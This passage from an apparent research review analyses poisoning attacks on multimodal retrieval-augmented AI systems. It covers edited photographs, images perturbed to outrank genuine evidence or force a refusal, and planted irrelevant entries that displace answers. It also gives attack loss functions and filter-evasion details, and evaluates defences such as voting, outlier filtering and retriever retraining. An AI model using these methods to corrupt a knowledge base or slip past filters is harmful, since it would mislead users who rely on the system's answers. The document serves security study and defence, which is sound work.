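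Carragher and colleagues treat this result as robustness, because the models answered from the picture they were given instead of repeating what they had learned, while Liang and colleagues treat much the same behaviour as a vulnerability. Both readings are reasonable, since a retrieval system is useful only if new evidence can change the model's answer. The generator would need to tell edited pictures from genuine ones, but the question and the picture may not contain enough information to do so.

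In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) looked for the part of a model that makes it follow a picture over its own knowledge. They showed two open models absurd scenes, such as a wolf howling at the sun, each with an unfinished sentence that common sense would complete differently. Without the picture, the models favoured the common-sense word in every case the researchers kept, but with it, one model did so in only 27% of cases and the other in 24%. The researchers traced much of the conflict to a small set of attention heads, components that carry information from one part of the input to another. Changing the weight of these heads made a model rely more on either the picture or its own knowledge.

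False text beside a genuine picture is less persuasive. In *Benchmarking Multimodal Knowledge Conflict for Large Multimodal Models*, Jia, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave models a picture with a false description and then asked multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o mini kept its own answer 66% of the time and adopted the false one 27% of the time. It adopted a wrong name for the subject of the picture only 11% of the time, but it adopted false facts that a picture can't contradict, such as a birth year, 43% of the time. If the picture itself shows the false fact, as in Vis-Poison, the model can't use the picture to check the text.

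Models can respond differently to the same evidence depending on whether it is presented as text or as an image. Lee and colleagues gave models a passage that contradicted what they had learned in training, either as text or as an image of that text. On one dataset, Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently followed the image version 2.5 times as often as the text version, and GPT-5.4 did so about 1.4 times as often. The difference was much smaller for most open models, and the LLaVA models followed the text more. Because the images contained only text, this is only indirect evidence about edited photographs, but it suggests that leading models don't generally discount information presented as an image.

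### Which edits work best

The success of an edit depends heavily on what it changes. These averages are for generators that received the poisoned picture directly.

| Edit | Example from the study | Target answer given |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | Red downspouts become black | 86.9% |
| Replacement | Rembrandt holds a sword instead of a book | 83.0% |
| Sign | A street sign carries a different name | 78.6% |
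| Surface | The spiral on a mantis becomes a star | 76.3% |
| Person | A third medallist gains facial hair | 74.0% |
| Shape | A bird's tail becomes shorter than its body | 59.2% |
| Scene | Light falls on an arch from above instead of below | 58.7% |
| Count | A coin has an even number of stars | 58.0% |
| Layout | A station clock moves to the far left | 53.9% |

With 140 questions per type, the differences among the last four types are too small to be very informative, but the gap between them and the colour edits is clear. Liang and colleagues suggest that the less effective edits require more precise reasoning about space, number or structure.

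Another explanation, from *Seeing or Knowing?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), is that models detect such changes but don't use them. The six small models tested tended to rely on the picture for colour and size, and on prior knowledge for count, weight and setting. One test used pictures of familiar animals with an extra leg, taken from *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025). Three models almost never reported the changed number. Yet when Li and colleagues reconstructed the pictures from the models' internal representations, people could still count the extra leg in 93% to 98% of the reconstructions.

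This explanation fits the results for colour, count and scene. It fits the shape results less well, because the shape edits include changes of size, and Li and colleagues found that models' answers about size follow the picture. Prior knowledge also can't explain every failed count edit. A model has a strong prior that a horse has four legs, but not about how many wrestlers at one Olympic event had beards.

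The sample gives each type of edit equal weight, although colour edits make up nearly a quarter of the 4,416 pictures and layout edits only 4%. Weighting the types by frequency would raise the average success rate from 69.8% to about 73%.

### Filters for pictures and captions

Liang and colleagues tested two filters on 180 poisoned pictures. The first, a 2023 forgery detector called TruFor, blocked seven (3.89%). The average score was 0.11, far below the default threshold of 0.5, so a slightly lower threshold would probably not have caught many more.

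That result may reflect TruFor's limits more than those of image forensics in general. TruFor and similar detectors look for traces that differ between the edited region and the rest of the picture. *TGIF2* (2026), a benchmark for detecting edits by generative models, explains that these traces disappear when a model regenerates the entire picture, as the editing model in Vis-Poison probably did. Detectors of synthetic images can still flag such pictures as generated, though they can't locate the change. TruFor is also not the strongest method for locating edits. On edits by diffusion models, the usual type of image generator, *SDiFL* (2025) measured an F1 score of 0.21 for TruFor and 0.37 for its own method.

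The second filter checked captions that GPT-5.4 wrote for the poisoned pictures. One program looked for hidden instructions, and a language model with web search looked for false claims. Together they blocked 41 of 180 (22.78%). Some captions therefore probably mentioned the edit, but some of the 41 could be false alarms, because Liang and colleagues don't report how many captions of genuine pictures the filter would block. The fact-checker also accepted any claim it found no clear evidence against, which lets through most details too obscure to appear on the web.

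The Vis-Poison paper also tests several attacks against the same text filter, using the same questions. The filter blocked every PoisonedEye entry and often blocked PoisonedRAG and MM-PoisonRAG, which state the false fact in words. Vis-Poison got through more often than any of them. This is a fairer comparison than most in this field, where each paper chooses its own defences, but it still favours Vis-Poison because a filter that reads only text is weakest against an attack that supplies no text. The same limitation applies to IRAG, a defence that isolates retrieved entries to reduce the influence of poisoned text. A fact-checker applied to the generator's final answer would at least be given the false claim, whichever attack produced it.

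### Three pictures instead of one

Passing only one picture to the generator favours the attacker, since nothing can contradict the poisoned picture. Liang and colleagues therefore took 180 cases in which the poisoned picture ranked first and gave the generators the top three pictures. The attack's average success rate fell from 70.6% to 63.1%. It fell most for Llama 4 Maverick, by 11.1 percentage points, and least for Qwen3.5, by 3.3.

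The small effect is unsurprising because the two extra pictures came from COCO, and a photograph of some other building can't correct a false claim about the Bull & Stirrup. The test shows that irrelevant pictures distract the generator a little, but not what a genuine photograph of the pub would do. Carragher and colleagues ran a closer test, giving models an edited picture and a conflicting unedited one. The models detected the conflict less than 1% of the time and picked one of the two answers apparently at random. Those were older and mostly small models, but if current ones behave similarly, a genuine picture would prevent about half of the false answers, and users would get no warning about the other half.

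Retrieving one picture also makes the attack harder in one respect, because the poisoned picture has to rank first. The test with three pictures leaves out every case in which it ranked second or third. The retriever in that test ranked it first for 84.1% of all questions on COCO. If the picture reached the top three for 94% or more, and worked equally well in any position, the full attack would succeed at least as often with three pictures as with one:

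0.841 × 0.706 ≈ 0.94 × 0.631

### A collection without rivals

The main weakness of the design is that the collection seems to lack the genuine photograph. Liang and colleagues describe adding only the poisoned picture to COCO or Flickr30k, which are collections of everyday photographs. WebQA's questions are about particular pubs, paintings and species, and these collections would seldom contain another picture of the same subject. The poisoned picture was probably the only relevant one in most searches, yet it failed to rank first for 12% to 43% of questions. By contrast, the tests of MM-PoisonRAG and MM-MEPA kept the genuine entry in the collection.

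On Wikipedia, the genuine photograph would normally be available for retrieval alongside the edited one. The edit hardly changes the embedding, so the two should score almost the same, and each could have a nearly equal chance of ranking first. If each ranked first half the time, the full success rate of 40% to 65% would fall to about 20% to 33%, and other photographs of the subject would lower it further. An attacker could avoid this by replacing the genuine picture in the article, at least until a volunteer noticed.

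The success rates also exclude the 27% of questions where the procedure failed to produce a suitable picture. Liang and colleagues justify this by noting that the attacker makes the pictures in advance and would not plant a failed one. That is reasonable for an attacker who can choose among many questions, but not for one who cares about a single question. In a separate test with 180 questions, GPT-5.4 gave the target answer for 73.9% of the pictures that passed the check and 60.0% of all pictures, including rejected ones. If retrieval is unaffected, the same proportional drop would lower the success rates from 40–65% to roughly 33–53%. More attempts per question would recover some of that loss.

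One model, Gemma 4-31B, wrote the wrong answers, planned the edits, checked the pictures and judged the generators' replies, so an error it repeated across these steps could inflate the results. But human annotators mostly agreed with it. Cohen's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, was 0.89 for judging whether a reply matched the target answer and 0.73 for checking the pictures.

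The attack is also limited to facts that a picture can show. It suits WebQA's image questions better than InfoSeek's, which can ask for facts such as a construction date. An edit could change that date only if it appeared on a sign or plaque in the photograph. A volunteer who knows the painting would probably notice a sword added to Rembrandt's hand, but few people remember the colour of a pub's downspouts well enough to notice a change.

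## One Pic and FAIRP: images altered to be retrieved

Vis-Poison's pictures rank well because they stay close to a genuine photograph of the subject. An attacker who knows the retriever's parameters can instead perturb an unrelated picture to raise its ranking. Two attacks work this way and supply no text with the picture. One Pic, which Shereen and colleagues posted in April 2025 and published in a journal in 2026, alters a picture of a document page so that the system retrieves it and gives the attacker's chosen reply. FAIRP, which Ju and colleagues described in November 2026, alters unrelated pictures so that they displace the evidence the system needs.

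### Pictures of pages

Software that extracts text from PDFs often loses their charts, tables and layout. Some newer systems therefore store a screenshot of each page and use text-to-image search to compare the user's question directly with the screenshots. A vision-language model then reads the answer from the retrieved page.

One Pic's attacker adds a single page to such a collection. Shereen and colleagues suggest that the attacker could be an insider, or an outsider who publishes a document where a crawler will find it, such as on Wikipedia. But the attack suits uploaded documents better than encyclopedia articles. If a collection held screenshots of Wikipedia articles, an editor could change an article's words and pictures but not the individual pixels of the screenshot.

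### Tuning one page for two models

The attacker starts with an ordinary page that is irrelevant to every question and perturbs it to meet the retrieval and generation conditions at the same time. Let Q⁺ be the questions the attacker wants to affect and Q⁻ the others. For a poisoned page I′, the attacker minimises

L = λ₁ L_R + λ₂ L_G

The first part covers retrieval:

L_R = Σ sim(q, I′) over Q⁻ − Σ sim(q, I′) over Q⁺

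Reducing L_R moves the page closer to the target questions and further from the rest. The second part covers the answer:

L_G = −Σ log P(target answer | q, I′) over Q⁺ − Σ log P(correct answer | q, I′) over Q⁻

P is the generator's probability of giving that answer. The Q⁻ terms make the attack harder to notice because they train the page so that it doesn't change other answers, even if the system retrieves it. In the experiments, λ₁ was 2, λ₂ was 1, and each colour value could change by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

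In the targeted version, Q⁺ contains one question or a few. In the universal version, Q⁺ contains every question the attacker has collected, Q⁻ is empty, and the target answer is a refusal, "I will not reply to you!" The global attack by Ha and colleagues also uses one picture against every question, but One Pic does so without a caption.

### Results with three retrievers

Shereen and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 pages about artificial intelligence. They compared CLIP with ColPali and GME, two newer retrievers whose training included document pages. The table shows how often the poisoned page ranked first when the attacker knew both the retriever and the generator, averaged over three small generators. They tested the universal attack on questions that the attacker had not used for tuning.

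| | CLIP | ColPali | GME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right page first, before the attack | 21% | 67% | 58% |
| One target question | 100% | 53% | 73% |
| Two unrelated questions | 100% | 57% | 47% |
| Five related questions | 83% | 15% | 21% |
| Every question | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Every question, poisoned page in top five | 100% | 5% | 16% |

The universal attack works well only against CLIP, a poor choice for this task because it found the right page for about one question in five even before the attack. The two retrievers an operator would more likely use never ranked the universal page first. Results were similar on a second collection, 1,538 pages of restaurant companies' sustainability reports, where the universal page ranked first for 71% to 73% of questions with CLIP and for at most 5% with the others.

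The targeted attack is a threat to all three retrievers, but the evidence is limited. The row for one target question covers only a single question, which the researchers attacked from five starting pages with each generator, so ColPali's 53% is 8 runs out of 15. On the sustainability reports, the same attack put the altered page first in every run with every retriever.

The modality gap may explain CLIP's weakness. When Shereen and colleagues plotted the embeddings, CLIP's questions formed a cluster well away from its pages. With ColPali and GME, questions and pages were mixed together, and no single region held all the questions. This is the first evidence in this report that an encoder with a small gap resists hubs, but the three models also differ in size and training.

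ColPali's way of scoring pages gives it some extra protection. It has a separate embedding for each small part of the question (qᵢ) and of the page (pⱼ), and it adds up the best matches:

score = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · pⱼ)

When the researchers replaced the maximum with an average, a universal page ranked first for 25% of questions instead of 0%. An average presumably lets a page raise its score by being slightly similar to everything, while the maximum rewards a close match for each part of the question.

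### Whether the generator gives the chosen reply

One Pic uses text embeddings to measure how similar the generator's answer is to the target answer, rather than marking answers right or wrong. The generator sees only the poisoned page as evidence. A score of 1 means that it repeated the target word for word.

In the test with one target question, attacks that had failed completely still scored about 0.46 on this scale, because a right and a wrong answer to the same question share much of their wording. The score of 0.55 for a page tuned against ColPali and the generator InternVL3 is therefore only slightly above that of a failed attack. Pages tuned against GME scored at least 0.97 with all three generators.

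A failed universal attack scores about zero, so its results are clearer. With GME, the scores were 0.99 or higher. The page could almost always make the generator refuse, but the retriever never ranked it first. Getting the page retrieved is harder than making the generator refuse, at least against modern retrievers.

When the researchers retrieved five pages instead of one, the universal attack's score against CLIP dropped from 0.93 to −0.02, because the attacker had tuned the page to be read alone. When the attacker prepared for five pages, the score rose to 0.54. Paraphrasing the questions had little effect on retrieval, except that ColPali ranked the targeted page first less often.

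Another defence used a vision-language model to judge whether the retrieved page and the answer were relevant to the question. Two of the three models tested as judges rejected nearly every attack. An attacker could fool a judge by including it when tuning the malicious page, and Shereen and colleagues conclude that such judges don't make the system more robust. That seems too pessimistic, because a page tuned to fool some judges did not fool a different one. An operator who keeps the choice of judge secret might still benefit.

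### One Pic against unknown models

Shereen and colleagues tested what happens when the attacker tunes the page on the wrong models. The table shows the attack on one question.

| Attacker's knowledge | Poisoned page first | Similarity to target answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither model | 0% | 0.46 |
| Generator only | 0% | 0.85 |
| Retriever only | 76% | 0.45 |

A page tuned on the wrong retriever never reached the top five, and a page tuned on the wrong generator was retrieved but had no useful effect on the answer. The full attack therefore requires tuning on both the retriever and the generator that the system uses. Tuning on several models at once did not help if the system's own models were not among them. When they were included, the page still always ranked first with CLIP, but only in 40% of runs with ColPali and never with GME.

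Liang and colleagues also describe One Pic as weak against unknown models, citing a separate paper on attacks against vision-language models. One Pic's own results are more direct evidence because they cover retrieval as well as generation.

Outsiders did better by asking an image generator for a suitable picture. Pictures from Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked first in 60% to 100% of runs, depending on the retriever, but usually left the answer near the failure level. GPT-5's pictures ranked first in only 20% to 40% of runs but brought the answer much closer to the target. These pictures worked partly because they contained the false claim in text that a person could read. The method failed completely as a universal attack. It also wasn't fully black-box, because the researchers' request named the retriever, the generator and the collection.

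### Displacing the evidence

An attacker who doesn't need a particular answer can tune the picture for the retriever alone. FAIRP does this in a system where users send a photograph with a question and the retriever compares fused embeddings of pictures and text. The attacker uploads a few pictures unrelated to the question. The system captions each one, as it does any new picture, and stores the picture and caption together. If these entries fill the top results, the generator never receives the entry with the answer.

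In one of Ju and colleagues' examples, a vision-language model couldn't identify a grape species without retrieval. With clean retrieval it correctly answered *Vitis labrusca*, and after the attack it answered "Unknown".

The planted entries contain nothing false, so a filter that compares each caption with its picture should accept them, and so should a fact-checker. Caption-picture filters also missed most of MM-PoisonRAG's and MM-MEPA's entries, but those contained false claims that a better filter might find. The only fault in these entries is that they are irrelevant to the question, which nobody can detect by inspecting the entries alone. Ju and colleagues therefore recommend checking retrieved entries against the user's question.

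A reranker that reads the captions might do this, since a caption about a cycling trick should rank low for a question about grapes, whatever the picture's embedding. As with Spa-VLM, the retriever would have to pass the reranker more entries than the attacker planted. Ju and colleagues did not test a reranker.

### The retrieval margin and the caption loss

The attacker tunes only the picture, but the system ranks the picture and its caption together. An accurate caption of an irrelevant picture lowers the score. To compensate, FAIRP aims for a picture that beats the best genuine entry by a margin κ before the caption is added:

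L_r = max(0, b + κ − s)

Here, s is the similarity between the picture's embedding and the query's fused embedding, and b is the score of the best genuine entry. The loss is zero when s is at least b + κ. Ju and colleagues set κ to 0.3.

An invented example shows why the margin matters. Suppose that the caption has a similarity of c to the query and r to the picture, and that all single embeddings have length 1. The fused score is then

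(s + c) / √(2 + 2r)

If b is 0.60, c is 0.15 and r is 0.10, a picture that only equals the best genuine entry (s = 0.60) scores 0.51 and loses, while one that meets the margin (s = 0.90) scores 0.71 and wins. When b is above 0.70, the picture can't reach the full margin because cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so the process keeps raising s until it has used all its steps.

The perturbation might also change what the captioning model writes. A strange caption could alert a reviewer, so FAIRP adds a second loss. If w₁ to w_T are the words of the original picture's caption, the attacker also minimises

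L_c = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁, x)

where p is the captioner's probability of writing the next word of the original caption when it receives the altered picture x. This loss is small when the captioner would still write the same thing. A third loss keeps the picture looking natural, but FAIRP sets no fixed limit on how far a pixel can move. The average image quality that Ju and colleagues report corresponds to a typical change of about 7 of 255 levels, close to One Pic's maximum.

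With the caption loss, 89.8% of the captions in the main experiments were identical to the originals, compared with 67.5% without it. Requiring identical wording is a strict test because the captions are 75 to 110 words long. The alterations can affect search while leaving most captions unchanged partly because only 30.9% of the image regions that mattered most for one task also mattered most for the other, compared with about 20% expected by chance.

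### What 77.6% counts

In the main experiment, the attacker knew the queries and planted three pictures for each of 1,000 queries in a knowledge base of all 481,782 InfoSeek entries. The system retrieved three entries per query, and the experiment covered three retrievers and four generators. The average success rate was 77.6%. In the category version, the attacker tuned three pictures towards the centre of each of 25 categories and planted all 75 at once. The average success rate over 740 queries was 51.6%.

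Ju and colleagues calculate these shares only over queries that the generator got wrong without retrieval and right with clean retrieval. An attack succeeds if at least one planted entry reaches the top three and the answer becomes wrong. In the known-query test, 35 to 262 of the 1,000 queries qualified, depending on the models and on whether fixed rules or a language model judged the answers. The table averages over these combinations.

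| | Known query | Shared category |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without retrieval | 17.4% | 18.0% |
| Correct with clean retrieval | 30.4% | 37.2% |
| Correct after poisoning | 17.2% | 32.5% |
| Queries that qualified | 140 of 1,000 | 148 of 740 |
| Successful attacks | 111 | 76 |

On known queries, the attack made the system about as accurate as it would be with no knowledge base. This is a serious result, although it means about 11% of all queries went from right to wrong, not 77.6%.

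The category result is weaker than it appears from the 51.6% figure. The attack changed about 10% of the 740 answers from right to wrong, yet accuracy fell by only 4.7 percentage points, so roughly 41 other answers must have changed from wrong to right. With SigLIP as the retriever and Qwen2.5-VL as the generator, the success rate was 53.5% as judged by the language model, while accuracy rose slightly, from 41.2% to 41.5%. Changing the retrieved entries evidently corrects some answers too, which the success rate does not count. The category centres also came from the same pool of queries as the test, so a real attacker with a less representative sample might do worse.

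Errors in judging the answers probably matter less. In a sample of 300 answers, the fixed rules rejected 19 of the 87 that human annotators considered correct, and the language model accepted 21 of the 213 that the annotators considered incorrect. The two methods err in opposite directions but gave similar average success rates.

### A wrong answer and a chosen one

FAIRP's attacker can't choose which wrong answer the generator gives. The generator might respond that it doesn't know, as in the grape example, or state something false, as when it answered "USA" and the correct answer was Brazil. Ju and colleagues count both as successes and don't report how often each occurred.

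A user who gets "Unknown" knows to look elsewhere, but one who gets a false country may believe it. One Pic's universal attack is relatively easy to notice because every affected user sees a refusal. Its targeted version and Vis-Poison's edited photographs are meant to produce a particular falsehood, so they are more useful for spreading disinformation. FAIRP is better suited to making a system unreliable on a subject or hiding an answer.

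Although the attacker cannot control the system's answer, removing the evidence can stop the system from giving a fact that an edited photograph could rarely falsify, such as a construction date.

### Filling every place

Displacement works best when planted entries fill every retrieved place. Ju and colleagues showed this with SigLIP and a search by picture alone. A single planted picture reached the top three for every query, but the attack succeeded only 22.8% of the time, as judged by fixed rules. Three planted pictures raised success to 95.2%. An irrelevant entry leaves the genuine entries beside it intact, so the generator can still use them, whereas a false statement can mislead the generator even when it appears next to the truth.

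The attacker therefore has to plant more pictures as the system retrieves more entries. This may be easier for FAIRP than for MRAG-Corrupter, because a collection that allows only one entry per subject could hold several unrelated pictures but not five pairs about one church. Volunteers on a public site would also have no false claim to correct, though they might reject a picture that serves no purpose.

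Rewording the question gave limited protection. Ju and colleagues reworded each question twice for the queries on which the attack had succeeded, keeping the photograph unchanged. On average, the attack still succeeded on 84.4% of these queries. That is about 65% of all qualifying queries, since the original attack had succeeded on 77.6%. Searching with the original question and three rewordings, then merging the rankings, reduced average success to 60.1%.

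Mild image processing also did little to stop the attacks. The researchers took 100 successful attacks and processed the planted pictures before the search. After compression, blurring or cropping, 93 to 96 of the attacks still worked. When they shrank each picture to 90% of its size and enlarged it again, 74 still worked. Stronger processing might stop more attacks, but it would also remove detail from genuine pictures.

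When Ju and colleagues reused the pictures on WebQA, 48.6% to 68.5% of the attacks succeeded if the search ignored stored captions, and 1.6% to 13.6% succeeded if captions counted for half the score. One likely reason for the higher rates is that the attacker had tuned the pictures towards a mixture of a photograph and a question, which would bring them closer to text in general than ordinary pictures are, much like the hubs in MM-PoisonRAG's global attack.

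### What FAIRP's attacker needs to know

Ju and colleagues assume white-box access to the retriever's image encoder and to the captioner, but no access to the generator.

Access to the retriever is essential. Unaltered pictures and pictures with random noise never reached the top three, and pictures tuned for one retriever reached the top three with another only 3% of the time. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks on RAG, makes the general point that such access is often unrealistic, though it can be realistic when the operator uses a public retriever.

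Access to the captioner matters much less. It hides the attack but does not raise the pictures' ranking, and two thirds of the captions stayed identical without it. The caption loss made the most difference when one model both retrieved and captioned the pictures. With BLIP in both roles, 73.2% of captions stayed unchanged with the loss, compared with only 1.8% without it. But in that case, an attacker who has the retriever already has the captioner.

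FAIRP's formula also uses the score of the best genuine entry, which the attacker can calculate only with a copy of the collection. Anyone can copy a public benchmark, but not a company's private files. An attacker without a copy could instead make the similarity as high as possible. The known-query version also requires the user's exact photograph, and rewording the question doesn't test what happens when the photograph changes.

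The retriever requirement could become a smaller obstacle if perturbations transfer better between models. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) presents a method whose average success rate on unknown models was 47% to 71%, depending on which model the attacker used for tuning. The tests covered older models and a different task, matching pictures with texts, in which a planted picture did not have to outrank hundreds of thousands of genuine entries.

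## Defences built for poisoned image-text retrieval

Most of the defences tested in the attack papers were existing methods, such as paraphrasing, image purification and forgery detection, and the researchers who tested them had also designed the attacks. Only a few teams have tried to build a defence specifically for image-text retrieval. More defences exist for text-only RAG, and some of those ideas can be applied to images.

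### IRAG

IRAG, which Luo, Feng and colleagues presented at the ACM Web Conference in 2026, screens entries after the retriever has returned them. According to Liu and colleagues, who built the rival defence DSPrompt, IRAG examines the images and checks whether each one matches its text. They say it also compares several references for the same question and separates out the suspicious ones, which Luo and colleagues call hazard separation. Liang and colleagues add that IRAG isolates the retrieved entries from one another, so that a poisoned text has less influence on the answer.

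The matching check is unlikely to stop many attacks by itself. The false captions in MM-MEPA fit their pictures about as well as genuine captions do, and FAIRP's planted entries contain nothing false. IRAG's protection therefore depends largely on comparing entries, and Liu and colleagues point out that this comparison requires several redundant references per question. A collection with one article per subject often can't supply them.

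Neither team tested IRAG, so their comments are judgements about its design. Liu and colleagues also object that such filters add work to every question, and that this work grows with the size of the database. The filters do add work, but it is unlikely to grow with the database if a filter examines only the entries already retrieved.

Edited photographs like Vis-Poison's are probably the hardest case for IRAG, because the false claim is in the image rather than the text. The defence would work only if another photograph of the same subject contradicted the edit.

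### One answer per entry

The idea of isolating entries comes from RobustRAG, a text-only defence described in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024). An ordinary system gives the generator all the retrieved passages at once, so one false passage can affect how the generator processes the others. RobustRAG divides the passages into groups, generates an answer from each group separately, and combines the answers. A poisoned passage can then corrupt only its own group's answer.

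Combining free text is harder than counting votes. "Mount Everest" and "Sagarmatha" are both correct names for the highest mountain, but a simple count would treat them as different answers. RobustRAG has two aggregation methods to deal with this. The basic arithmetic is easier to follow with a plain majority vote and one entry per group. If the system retrieves k entries and p of them are poisoned, the correct answer wins when

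k − p > p, or p < k/2

This assumes that every genuine entry leads to the correct answer, in which case an attacker needs three poisoned entries out of five to win the vote. In an encyclopedia, however, perhaps only one of the genuine entries is about the right subject. If the generator outputs "I don't know" for the others, two poisoned entries outvote the correct answer by 2 to 1.

| Poisoned entries among five | Every genuine entry has the answer | One genuine entry has the answer |
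|---|---|---|
| 0 | Correct, 5 to 0 | Correct, 1 to 0 |
| 1 | Correct, 4 to 1 | Tie, 1 to 1 |
| 2 | Correct, 3 to 2 | False, 2 to 1 |
| 3 | False, 3 to 2 | False, 3 to 1 |
| 5 | False, 5 to 0 | False, 5 to 0 |

Even the middle column is optimistic, because generators can answer wrongly from genuine evidence. Suppose two entries are poisoned and each of the three genuine ones independently produces the correct answer 90% of the time. The correct answer then wins outright only if all three produce it, which happens about 73% of the time (0.9³).

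Many of the attacks plant at least as many entries as the system retrieves. PoisonedRAG and Spa-VLM plant five per question against systems that retrieve five, MRAG-Corrupter plants five against a system that retrieves three, and FAIRP plants three against a system that retrieves three. Vis-Poison plants one picture against a system that retrieves one. If planted entries take every place, a vote among the retrieved entries includes no genuine ones.

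A system would have to retrieve 11 entries to outvote five poisoned ones, and all six genuine entries would have to produce the correct answer. It would also need 11 calls to the generator instead of one. An attacker who can plant entries easily could respond by planting more. Larger groups reduce the number of calls but weaken the vote. If ten entries form five pairs, three poisoned entries in different pairs can corrupt three of the five answers, even though seven of the ten entries are genuine.

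Voting would affect FAIRP differently because its entries are irrelevant instead of false. A single genuine entry retrieved with them might win by casting the only vote, but without one the system has no evidence for an answer.

### What a certificate covers

RobustRAG is called certifiably robust because there is a proven limit on the damage poisoning can do. For a given question, the proof covers every possible set of poisoned passages up to a stated number, whatever they contain. This is stronger than a test against known attacks, since even an attacker who knows the defence can't push the damage past the limit by rewording the poison. But the guarantee doesn't hold if there are more poisoned passages than the stated number, and the proof doesn't rule that out.

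Liu and colleagues say that text-only designs of this kind do not extend easily to images, because an attacker can change pixels continuously. This matters less for the vote, which counts each entry once whether its picture or its text is false. It is harder to limit how many false entries reach the vote, because perturbed pictures easily take up retrieved places.

Both voting and systems with no explicit defence work best when the collection states the correct answer several times. In Zhang and colleagues' five text collections, the success rate of one variant of the attack in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* fell from 88–99% of questions to 12–44% after the largest addition of correct passages. An operator could likewise add independent sources about each subject. This takes more storage and may introduce new errors, but the system doesn't have to identify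 which entries are false.

### Removing the odd entries

Other text-only defences remove suspicious passages before they reach the generator. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) looks for the largest set of retrieved documents that don't contradict one another, known in graph theory as a maximum independent set. If three truthful documents contradict two false ones, it keeps the three truthful ones. The paper suggests following this filter with a voting method like RobustRAG's, but three false documents that agree with one another would defeat both steps.

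*RAGSentinel* (2026) runs each retrieved document through a second language encoder, called a surrogate, and removes those whose internal representations are outliers. It comes with a guarantee, provided that most of the retrieved documents are genuine. When most are poisoned, a genuine document may be the outlier, and the filter could remove the only correct evidence.

RAGSentinel was tested against attackers who knew how it worked. Attack success rates stayed low across three text datasets, three families of language model and three types of attack. However, these attackers could only approximate the surrogate, and the paper leaves open what happens if an attacker can query it directly. An operator would therefore have to keep the surrogate private. RAGSentinel reads only text, so it wouldn't detect a false detail in a photograph.

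Other defences rely on the generator's parametric knowledge. According to *DenialRAG* (2026), TrustRAG removes passages that seem inconsistent with that knowledge or with other evidence, and AstuteRAG asks the model to reconcile the passages with that knowledge before answering. InstructRAG only tells the model to be sceptical, and basic prompt injection still worked against InstructRAG in ReliabilityRAG's evaluation. Checking against parametric knowledge is least useful for obscure subjects.

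Zhang and colleagues compared seven defences for text RAG under the same conditions. Changing the prompts or the retrieval procedure helped against attacks that make a system refuse to answer, but gave little protection against attacks that make it give an answer chosen by the attacker. Detectors had a negligible effect on most attacks. Methods that combined detection with other changes did best, but were only partly effective.

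### Choosing between text, pictures and memory

*Trust Before Fusion* (Eletter, Aijaz and Nakov, 2026) describes a system that chooses which evidence to use for each question. The system writes three answers: one without retrieval, one from the retrieved text, and one from the text plus a picture. A language model then reads the answers, the text, and the picture's caption and source, rates how reliable the text is, and recommends an answer. The highest-scoring version, Field-Selector, gives the answer written without retrieval if the text looks weak, suspicious or contradictory. Otherwise it follows the model's recommendation.

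The researchers tested this on 110 factual questions. For each question, they paired true or false text with a genuine picture or one of seven kinds of misleading picture, which gave 16 conditions. The misleading pictures included genuine photographs with false captions, much as in MM-MEPA, and photographs edited to show something false, as in Vis-Poison. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how strongly trusted evidence supported it.

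With GPT-4o mini, a system that always used both text and picture scored 0.908 when the text was true and 0.490 when it was false, an average of 0.699. Field-Selector averaged 0.816. But a simpler method that judged only the text and ignored pictures scored 0.800, and the difference of about 1.5 points was not statistically significant.

Most of the improvement therefore came from recognising bad text. These questions could be answered from text, and there was only one picture alongside several passages, so the result is weak evidence about systems that answer from pictures alone. The model that makes the choice also never receives the picture's pixels. If an edited photograph has a truthful caption, the model might be able to detect the edit only from the answer that used the picture.

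Eletter and colleagues also tried a vote, choosing whichever of the three answers was worded most like the other two, but Field-Selector did better. One probable reason is that the answers from text alone and from text plus a picture depend on the same passages. If those passages are false, the two answers may agree and outvote the answer without retrieval. RobustRAG avoids this problem by giving each group different evidence.

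Falling back on memory has a price when the evidence is honest. Suppose that a system answers 60% of questions correctly with retrieval and 15% without it, and that the selector wrongly distrusts the evidence for a tenth of questions. It would lose 4.5 percentage points of accuracy:

0.10 × (0.60 − 0.15) = 0.045

The loss would be smaller for questions about famous people, because models often know about them. PaLI was seldom right on Encyclopedic-VQA without retrieval, so most false alarms there would deprive the user of a correct answer that retrieval could have provided. The method also takes at least four model calls per question, three for the answers and one to choose between them.

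The researchers prepared the misleading evidence in advance and did not tune it against the selector. A real attacker could write several false passages that support one another, and these might look more reliable than genuine passages that differ on small points.

### DSPrompt: retraining the retriever

DSPrompt acts earlier, by making poisoned entries rank lower. Liu and colleagues reason that genuine entries score well because their content is relevant, whereas perturbed pictures do so because the encoder is too sensitive to tiny pixel changes. Making the encoder less sensitive to those changes should lower the poisoned entries' scores and leave the genuine entries' scores about the same.

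Retraining a whole encoder takes a lot of compute and could worsen ordinary searches. DSPrompt instead leaves the existing parameters unchanged and inserts a few soft prompts into each layer. Soft prompts are learned lists of numbers that the encoder processes along with the picture or text. They increase the encoder's parameter count by less than 1%.

Training is a contest. At each step an attacker perturbs a picture and picks the false text that ranks highest with the current retriever. The defender then adjusts the soft prompts θ to reduce

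L(θ) = L_rank + λ₁ L_sym + λ₂ L_anchor

L_rank pushes the genuine entry above the poisoned ones. L_sym matches in the other direction, from entries to questions, to discourage hubs like the one in MM-PoisonRAG's global attack. L_anchor keeps genuine questions and entries close to their original embeddings. Since the attacker produces new poison at every step, the defender can't succeed by memorising a fixed set of examples.

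The team trained the prompts on 5,000 questions and tested them on different ones. The retriever's training included the type of attack in the first two rows of the table, but not the attacks in the other two. The comparison method is RoCLIP, which re-matches images and texts.

| Attack and collection | Success with no defence | Success with RoCLIP | Success with DSPrompt | Same answer as the clean system, with DSPrompt |
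|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedEye on a class, Places365 | 81.2% | 26.0% | 6.7% | 93.2% |
| PoisonedEye on a class, ImageNet | 62.7% | 32.3% | 4.4% | 95.4% |
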